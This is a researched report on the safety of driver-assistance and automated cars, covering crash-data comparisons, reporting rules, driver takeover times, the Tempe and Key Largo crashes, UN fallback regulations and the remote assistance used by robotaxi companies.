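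Comparing supervised Teslas with manually driven ones is much better, and Tesla calls this the most direct test. Both groups use the same makes of car and the same crash detector, which removes most of the effect of vehicle age and differing crash definitions. But drivers still choose when to switch the system on, and they may well avoid it in heavy rain, in roadworks or at a junction where it has frightened them before. Those difficult miles then count as manual driving. Splitting the data into highway and non-highway doesn't solve this, because a quiet suburban street and a chaotic city junction both count as non-highway.

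Tesla guards against one obvious distortion by counting a crash against the system even if the driver took over, or the software disengaged, shortly before the impact.

Critics can misread the same numbers if they overlook changes in where the software is used. Motorhead found 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, up 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere from a year earlier, and concluded that the software had become less safe. But the share of supervised miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36% to 42%. A shift towards busier roads would raise the overall crash rate even if the software were as good as before on each kind of road.

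### A record of two drivers

Even a perfect comparison would not show how well the software drives, because a person is there to correct it. One system might make a potentially serious mistake every 10,000 miles, with a driver who catches 999 out of 1,000 of them. Another might make one every million miles, with a driver who catches nine out of ten. Both cars would crash once in 10 million miles, but without their drivers, the first would crash a hundred times as often as the second.

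NHTSA's figures show that counting only crashes with the automated system on can leave out those in which the test car hit the vehicle in front. In test cars with a safety driver, the system was on at the moment of impact in 156 rear-end crashes, and in all of them another vehicle hit the test car. In 21 more, the safety driver had deliberately switched the system off beforehand, and in 6 of those the test car hit the vehicle in front. Wiacek does not say whether the drivers were trying to prevent a crash that was already coming or caused it themselves.

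For a buyer, the combined record of driver and system is the relevant one, since a Level 2 system always needs a driver. Public data don't show a benefit even for the combination. Federal Level 2 crash reports don't include mileage, and a carmaker can report only the crashes it learns about. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that it prevented crashes. IIHS now warns that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Tesla's software is more capable than the systems in those studies, so it may do better, but Tesla has not released the data needed to show that.

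### Proposals for better reporting

In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on whether and how to continue the Standing General Order. In its reply, IIHS (2026) asked for standardised monthly mileage by location from every fleet, and for a database that researchers could download and use without weeks of cleaning. Each crash would have one up-to-date record, with coded types of damage and the same injury scale that police use.

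Several of its other requests would apply directly to Tesla. Companies could no longer redact a whole description, and they would have to state which level of automation was on immediately before impact and whether a remote person was advising the car or driving it. At present Motorhead has to work that out from the descriptions, and in two of Tesla's five remote-driving crashes the form had no mention of a remote operator.

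The carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objects to the order in its current form and argues that NHTSA has underestimated the work involved. The agency expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, but manufacturers have to examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies, and about half of new cars now offer Level 2 steering. The group wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports, exempt minor damage, and count a crash only if the system was on within 5 seconds of it, as in European rules, instead of the current 30.

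The case for exempting minor damage is good. IIHS had to discard most of the crashes it examined because they were too slight, and it would also accept a simpler procedure for these. Dropping Level 2 reports would be a greater loss. Without them, the public would not have learned of the Philadelphia crash or the other three involving test Cybercabs. The 5-second limit would also exclude a crash that happened, say, 10 seconds after the car handed control to its driver. Such crashes are among the most useful for judging whether handovers work.

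The two sides may be closer on mileage than they appear. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation takes no position on whether companies should have to report it, but complains that the present data are of limited use because they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles travelled. Companies can clearly produce the numbers, since California's Department of Motor Vehicles already requires them from firms with testing permits and recorded more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. But the Alliance also wants any new federal database to replace state and local reporting, which could end one of the few compulsory mileage records unless Congress or NHTSA included mileage in the new database.

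## How well do people take over when a car hands control back?

In driving simulators, people usually take over from an automated car within about three seconds of an alert. But they can respond quickly and still respond badly, and the average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, who are the most likely to crash. In real traffic, people who supervise a capable system also tend to stop watching the road, and the system may fail without alerting them.

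### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h towards a crash scene that blocks its lane, and the person in the driver's seat is reading something on a phone. When the takeover request sounds, that person has to notice it, look up, understand the scene, choose between braking and changing lanes, do it, and steady the car. Some of these steps overlap, so the driver may grab the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

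Researchers usually measure the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses this definition. An action generally counts as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or moves the brake pedal by more than 10%. The measurement stops before the driver has regained stable control, and it does not distinguish a safe swerve from a swerve into another car.

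Hands on the wheel are even weaker evidence that a driver is ready. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which people took about the same time to get into position to drive in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Deciding what to do takes longer when the situation is complicated. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, also cited in the review, young drivers with no other task needed an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. If their hands reach the wheel equally fast in both cases, a sensor in the wheel cannot detect whether they have understood the traffic.

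### Typical times and causes of delay

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average times for different groups and conditions. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

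To find out what delays people, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | Not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | No traffic | +0.49 s |
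| Hands-free visual task | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | Driver cannot | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request | No request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration | Visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and alert type each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported, because it also appeared in comparisons between studies and in a statistical model that combined both approaches. Putting down a phone and reaching for the wheel can take longer than noticing and processing the alert. Age had no consistent effect. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and choose to take over sooner.

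The average takeover times are probably too low for a driver facing a first, unexpected request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. The search for studies ended in December 2018, so the analysis predates most cars now on sale. Drivers may respond differently to newer alerts and displays, although they still have to put down their phones.

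### Why more time makes people slower but safer

Drivers who have longer to take over generally use some of the extra time. They can check the mirrors or adjust their seat before steering, so a slower takeover may be better. Liang and colleagues use the term "takeover buffer" for the time left to carry out the manoeuvre after the driver's first input.

The review lists results from experiments by Gold and colleagues (2013), Dogan and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues (2024). The average buffer is the time budget minus the mean takeover time.

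| Experiment | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Average buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Dogan | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.72 s |
| Dogan | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| Wu | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| Wu | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| Wu | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| Wu | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When Gold's team gave drivers two more seconds to take over, the drivers responded 0.79 seconds later but had 1.21 seconds more to complete the manoeuvre. People with very little time often respond quickly but badly, by braking hard or swerving. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat it as a goal in itself.

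Researchers have not agreed on how much warning a car should give before the driver must take over. Experiments often allow 7 seconds, but Gold's team found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommendations in the studies Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies test different situations and judge success differently. To give more warning, the car must detect the problem from further away. At 120 km/h, it travels 233 metres in 7 seconds and 500 metres in 15.

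Warning drivers too early may also cause problems, because they can mistake the request for a false alarm or find the wait annoying. The published version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), describes an inverted U, in which performance improves as drivers get more time and then gets worse. The preprint presented this curve as a hypothesis for others to test, and its measure of performance includes comfort as well as safety. The decline mostly reflects annoyance and inefficiency, so it is a weak argument for giving drivers less time.

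### The slowest drivers

A time budget that suits the average driver can be far too short for slower drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. Takeover times also have a long tail, because they can't be less than zero but some people take very long.

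Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, close to the figures for several conditions in Liang's review, and follow a log-normal distribution, a standard choice for times with a long tail. In an experiment cited in the review that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' chosen limit.

| Time budget | Drivers who take over too late | Drivers with less than 4 s left, or too late |
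|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 98% |
| 7 s | 2% | 41% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 4% |
| 15 s | 0.01% | 0.1% |

With 7 seconds' warning, the average driver has exactly 4 seconds left after responding, but about two drivers in five have less. These percentages are somewhat optimistic for longer warning times, because real drivers would use some of the extra time before responding.

The slowest responses matter most in a large fleet. If 0.3% of drivers respond too late, a million takeover requests would produce about 3,000 late responses. Experiments with 20 or 30 people are too small to measure anything that rare, and they normally exclude drivers who have fallen asleep. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide what time budget is safe.

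### Taking over in time and crashing anyway

Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, gave 30 Norwegian drivers aged 23 to 38 5 seconds to take over in a simulator. Each driver made three trips and had to take over a different way on each, using the pedals, a button or the steering wheel. On the last trip, the request came as two crashed vehicles appeared in the lane about 150 metres ahead. Ten drivers faced this emergency with each method.

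All but one of the 30 people took over within 5 seconds, but four crashed, so at least three hit the vehicles despite taking control in time. Three of the crashes involved the button, one the steering wheel and none the pedals.

Pressing the brake takes back control and slows the car for the obstacle, whereas pressing a button only takes back control. The button group had three crashes and the pedal group had none, though with ten drivers in each group this difference could easily be due to chance. But the pedal group also took over sooner, in 1.04 seconds on average compared with 2.49 for the button group. At their closest, drivers using the pedals were on average 3.07 seconds from hitting the vehicles, compared with 1.35 seconds for those using the button.

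About one in eight drivers crashed, even though they were fairly young, had practised the method just beforehand and were not reading or watching anything. With only 30 drivers, the data are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 4% to 31%.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang's analysis used a real car. A simulated crash cannot hurt anyone, so people may respond more slowly than they would on a road. Participants also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen, which may make them faster. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for showing what speeds up or slows down a takeover than for measuring exactly how many seconds it takes.

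Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers on the road, reported by four manufacturers, and calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's 2.72. Ordinary owners may not respond so fast, because the reports probably came from test programmes, in which trained drivers were paid to watch the road and could anticipate problems.

A simulator session is also too short to show how people behave after months of using a car that has almost always driven without needing their help. According to an older argument about automation, this is when we should expect the most trouble.

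### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the part left to people harder. She wrote mainly about control rooms in industrial plants, but nearly every step of her argument also applies to cars.

Designers automate tasks because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the parts they cannot automate, which are usually the rarest and hardest. The machine does the routine work, so people get less practice and their skills fade. They also have to watch for rare failures, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The person who has to step in is therefore out of practice, has not been following events closely, and faces a problem that the designers could not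 solve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Automation that makes drivers less attentive can either increase or reduce crashes overall. Suppose a driver without automation meets 100 dangerous situations and handles 99. If an automated system handles 90 of them, it leaves 10 for the less attentive driver, who handles only 8, so crashes double from 1 to 2. If the system handles 98 and the driver still handles four out of five of the rest, the average falls to 0.4 crashes. Whether automation helps depends on how quickly its failures become rarer compared with how quickly the driver gets worse at handling them.

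The driving evidence for this argument is strongest on attention, where much of it comes from crash investigations. Experiments also show that other traffic slows takeovers, so harder situations do demand more of the driver. Practice makes people faster in experiments, but a gain of one second within a single session does not show how much skill an owner loses over years of automated driving.

### Tempe, 2018

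On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system, as in a Level 2 car. Federal investigators at the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
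| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down until about 1 s before impact |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s | Receives no alert |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

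Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause before braking because it worried about false alarms. If the braking allowed after the pause could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving.

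No driver could have used an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact. An alert at 1.2 seconds would also have been too late for a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. If the alert had come when the car first detected Herzberg, that driver would still have had nearly 190 feet left, and police estimates of the car's braking imply that it could stop in about 75. But a takeover request works only if the system recognises in time that the driver needs to take over, and the software had not yet identified her as a hazard. If a car sounded an alert for every object beside its path, its driver would soon learn to ignore the sound.

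The operator was supposed to guard against this kind of failure. She was streaming a television show on a phone, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Her longest look away, about 15 minutes into the drive, lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described such distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency".

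Her inattention fits Bainbridge's prediction, though not quite the explanation behind it. She had put the phone in place before leaving the garage, so her inattention did not come from tiring after half an hour of concentration. A system that rarely needs help can make watching the road seem optional as well as dull.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's management. The company had a camera facing the operator but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one less than five months before the crash. A second person would have shared the monitoring and could have noticed that the first was watching television.

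### The Benavides case

Unlike Uber's operator, who was an employee with a camera pointed at her, George McGee was driving his own car, a 2019 Tesla Model S with the Level 2 system Autopilot. On April 25, 2019, he dropped his phone while driving near his home in Key Largo, Florida, and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

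The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) provides most of these facts. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road but left Autopilot steering. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but neither braked nor warned him. Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, that left about 150 feet to the Chevrolet. McGee was looking at the floor, and even a driver who braked hard at that instant would have needed nearly all of that distance to stop.

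McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He said he had understood that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. In a brief supporting Tesla, lawyers describe him as searching for the phone with one hand and steering with the other, so he may well have had a hand on the wheel without seeing the road.

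Tesla's system had repeatedly detected that the driver was inattentive. In the three months he owned the car, he received 23 "strikeouts", many less than 10 minutes apart, which locked him out of Autopilot for ignoring warnings. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

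NHTSA later found that many drivers in the Autopilot crashes it examined had braked or steered late or not at all. The court order quotes its conclusion that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention", although the system's capability encouraged drivers to trust it. An investigation of crashes cannot show how often Autopilot users are inattentive on ordinary trips, but McGee's 23 strikeouts suggest that a driver can be inattentive many times before a lapse leads to a crash.

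In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that these features were not standard in 2019, that no car at the time would have prevented the crash, and that more automatic braking could have caused rear-end collisions.

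The verdict still stands but is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in a decision made public in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs defended the verdict there in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to throw it out, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash.

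A jury's decision about legal liability doesn't measure how Autopilot affects attention. Alan Moore, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, who also testified for the plaintiffs, argued that McGee had become complacent because he expected the car to compensate for his lapses, but conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The record of the warnings McGee received is stronger evidence than either side's account of what he was thinking.

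### Can better monitoring, training and alerts solve the problem?

Defenders of shared driving can argue that both crashes involved poor safeguards. Uber did not check on its operator, and Tesla let McGee reset his strikeouts. A better car would track where the driver was looking, sound an effective alert, and stop driving for someone who kept ignoring it.

There is good but limited evidence that better alerts help drivers respond faster. In a few studies, drivers responded on average more than a second sooner to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Once a car has an audible alert, further refinements seem to add little. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating where the hazard is barely reduced takeover time, although they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. No alert helps if the car misses the hazard, as Uber's did until the last moments.

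There is also some support for training drivers. They respond about one second faster the second time they take over, and Zhang and colleagues recommend training over inventing new kinds of alert. But part of that improvement may come from expecting another request, which would not help an owner who gets one every few months. Training also cannot guarantee that drivers pay attention. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system as a factor in the Uber crash, and McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road.

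Monitoring drivers is the most direct way to address inattention, but warnings need to have consequences. The camera in Uber's car recorded the operator's behaviour but did not stop it. McGee's behaviour did not change even though Tesla's strikeouts interrupted it. After the Tempe crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time, changes the NTSB described as only a start. Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot after NHTSA's findings, and Cummings testified that the recall's stricter rules would "probably" have suspended McGee from using the system on the day of the crash. NHTSA counted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. That count alone does not show whether the remedy reduced the risk.

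Monitoring could also help a Level 3 car decide when to ask its driver to take over. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, so that someone holding a phone gets an earlier request than someone looking ahead. Researchers have already trained neural networks to predict takeover times from the position of the driver's eyes, hands and feet, or from physical signals such as skin responses. Earlier requests would help slower drivers if the car can detect the problem far enough ahead, but they would not help with a sudden failure or a driver who does not respond at all.

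## How does an automated car stop or ask for help?

The driver of a Level 3 car may not respond to an alert, and a robotaxi has no driver to alert, so both must be able to end a trip without a person driving. Engineers call this a fallback, and the right one depends on what has gone wrong and where the car is.

### From a fault to a response

An automated car may need to stop or ask for help because part of it has failed, such as a sensor or a steering motor. It may also need to do so because it is about to leave its operating domain, for example when fog is thickening or the mapped area is about to end. In other cases, every part works but the software cannot interpret the scene, such as when traffic cones could be closing either of two lanes.

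The car can detect most faults by continuously testing its own parts, and it can compare its position and the weather with the limits of its domain. An unclear scene is harder to detect, because the software can misread it and still report high confidence. In Tempe, Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so any fallback would have begun too late.

The next step is to compare the time left before something bad happens with the time each response takes. A car can predict a motorway exit minutes ahead, but a tyre can burst without warning.

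| Response | When it fits | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A backup has replaced a failed part, or the software has resolved its doubt | Everything needed for normal driving |
| Slow down | Rain or a weakened sensor has shortened the car's view | Normal driving, with enough sensing for the lower speed |
| Pull over | The trip must end, but the car can still drive | Steering, brakes, power, computing and a view to the side and rear, until the car reaches a safe spot |
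| Stop in lane | The car cannot safely go further | Brakes, steering to hold the lane, and a few seconds of power and computing |
| Ask a remote person | The car works but the scene is unclear | Normal driving and a data connection |

If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still brake and steer, though with more effort. A driverless car needs duplicate equipment instead. Waymo's safety reports describe a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails, a second braking system, a second steering motor with its own controller, and separate power supplies. A car that has switched to a backup may still drive well, but it should usually end the trip soon because it has no spare left for that part.

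The backup system also has to last long enough for the car to reach a good place to stop. Stopping in lane takes a few seconds, while reaching the next usable shoulder may take a minute or more. A cheaper backup system may therefore last only long enough to stop the car in its lane.

### The Level 3 sequence

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a Level 3 car must do when its driver must take back control. It covers systems for roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version, in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. The limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

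The table shows what happens when a car is travelling at 130 km/h and its driver never responds. It assumes the car holds its speed until it begins to stop, although the rules allow it to slow down sooner.

| Time after the takeover request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual alert with sound or vibration, turns off films and other entertainment on its screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
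| 4 s at the latest | Makes the alert stronger, with vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop | 361 m |
| 19 s | Comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

In an ordinary stop, the regulation requires the car to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. When the car knows in advance that its domain will end, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over while it still has room to stop before that point. At a steady 130 km/h, it must ask at least half a kilometre ahead.

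In simulators most people take over within about three seconds, so ten seconds is generous for a driver who is awake. The regulation sets no upper limit on how long the car may wait beyond ten seconds. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking, the car may begin to stop at once. If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, the car must brake or swerve by itself, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over.

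The car also has to check that its driver is available. In any 30-second period, it must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it gives a warning, then issues a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. If a driver fainted just after passing the check, the car could drive for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and another 10 before it begins to stop, covering about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The automated system would still be driving, so the delay would be dangerous only if something happened that the system could not handle.

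During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This rule deals with drivers who grab the wheel by reflex, but a camera can't detect whether someone looking at the traffic has understood it.

The car must stop wherever reduces the risk most. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the stop, which gives it a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. Systems limited to 60 km/h may stop in their own lane. The car stays there with its hazard lights on until a person moves it, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

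### Few Level 3 cars are left

Hardly anyone can now buy a new car that does this. United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, but a country's own law must also allow such systems. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that only a few countries have allowed them, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

Mercedes-Benz began offering its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. It worked at up to 60 km/h, and later up to 95 km/h. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026. Its technical chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that the system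 came too early, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

BMW decided to drop its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series in 2026, so neither of the German carmakers that pioneered Level 3 appears to offer it in a current model. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 plans in 2025. China approved two Level 3 cars, from Changan and Arcfox, in December 2025, but for trials rather than general sale.

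S&P Global attributes the retreat from Level 3 to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the shift of liability to the manufacturer. The same companies are now promoting Level 2 systems that work on far more roads. The effect on safety is mixed, because fewer drivers will have to return to driving after reading or watching a film, but more will have to supervise a capable system for hours, which people do badly.

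### The newer UN rules

Regulation 157 covers only cars with a driver on standby. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation, a format also meant for countries, such as the United States, that do not approve vehicles before sale.

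The new approach relies less on fixed numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must then present a safety case (a documented argument that the system can do all the driving safely) and keep monitoring the vehicles in use. The drafts still contain some numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) includes a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157.

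A safety case suits driverless cars better than fixed timings, because no single number of seconds would be right for both a motorway and an alley. But the result then depends on how well an assessor can challenge the manufacturer's argument. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

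### How a Waymo asks a question

A Level 4 car has to handle the whole fallback itself, but it can request help from a person when it is working properly and only the scene is unclear. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the car sends a question about which lane the cones close. Many such questions are multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*.

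The request goes to an available agent with the right certification. The agent can see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what just happened. The agent then answers the question, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent guides a car into a private driveway, where it would not normally go, so that a truck can get through a narrow street.

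Agents only give advice. The software keeps control of the car while it waits for an answer, and may creep forward or stop. It usually resolves the problem before anyone answers, and it can delay or reject the advice. In a video Waymo published, a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. If a stopped car still cannot continue, roadside staff go out and drive it away.

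Waymo and its competitors say their software can protect against human mistakes by rejecting a remote agent's advice. This is convincing for physical hazards, which the car can see for itself, but less so for the question the car asked, since software that could reliably recognise a wrong answer would seldom have needed to ask. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

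### What companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. All seven replied, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), but none disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
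| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | Finds a place to pull over |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not stated |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not stated |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Makes a controlled stop |
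| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms | Reaches a "safe state" |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed | Pulls off the freeway if nobody responds |

Waymo reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Half worked in the Philippines. A senior American team handled collisions, police and towing. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles, so the ratio may well have changed.

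These numbers limit how much help the cars could have received. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were then making 400,000 paid trips and driving 4 million miles a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could have given each trip an average of less than two minutes of attention, or about 11 seconds per mile. The true figures must be lower, because agents take breaks and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. The agents clearly weren't driving the fleet. But a few seconds of advice at the right moment can decide whether a trip succeeds, so Markey's request for the number of interventions is still reasonable.

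Markey's report also criticises the longer communication delay to the Philippines. An extra tenth of a second each way matters little for advice, because the whole exchange, from question to answer, takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. Markey's objection that the overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences is stronger, because the questions may depend on American road rules. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local rules and retests all agents every six months.

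### Remote driving

Delay matters much more when a person steers the car remotely. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 mph travels nearly 9 metres in that time, so the remote driver would be reacting to an outdated view of the road.

Tesla limits the effect of delays in remote control by keeping the speed low. Its remote operators may take direct control only as a last resort. The car must be stationary or nearly stationary when they take over, and they cannot then drive it faster than 10 mph. At that speed, it travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla argues in its letter that this lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for police or staff to reach it. Operators can also nudge a car a short way forwards or backwards.

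Letting a remote operator drive the car is an advantage, but it brings back the human errors that automation was supposed to remove. A remote operator was driving when one of Tesla's robotaxis mounted a kerb and hit a fence at 8 mph.

Waymo rejects remote driving, but has one tool that comes close to it. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle until it is out of the lane. Moving 10 metres this way would take about 11 seconds. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

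### The same stop in four places

The phrase "minimal risk condition" suggests that a stopped car is safe. How safe it is depends mostly on what is coming towards it.

On a quiet street, a car travelling at 25 mph can stop in about 16 metres if it brakes at the regulation's 4 m/s². Anyone behind will probably be moving slowly and can wait or drive round. Stopping there mostly just causes delay, so it is sensible for the car to stop and ask a remote person when it has almost any doubt.

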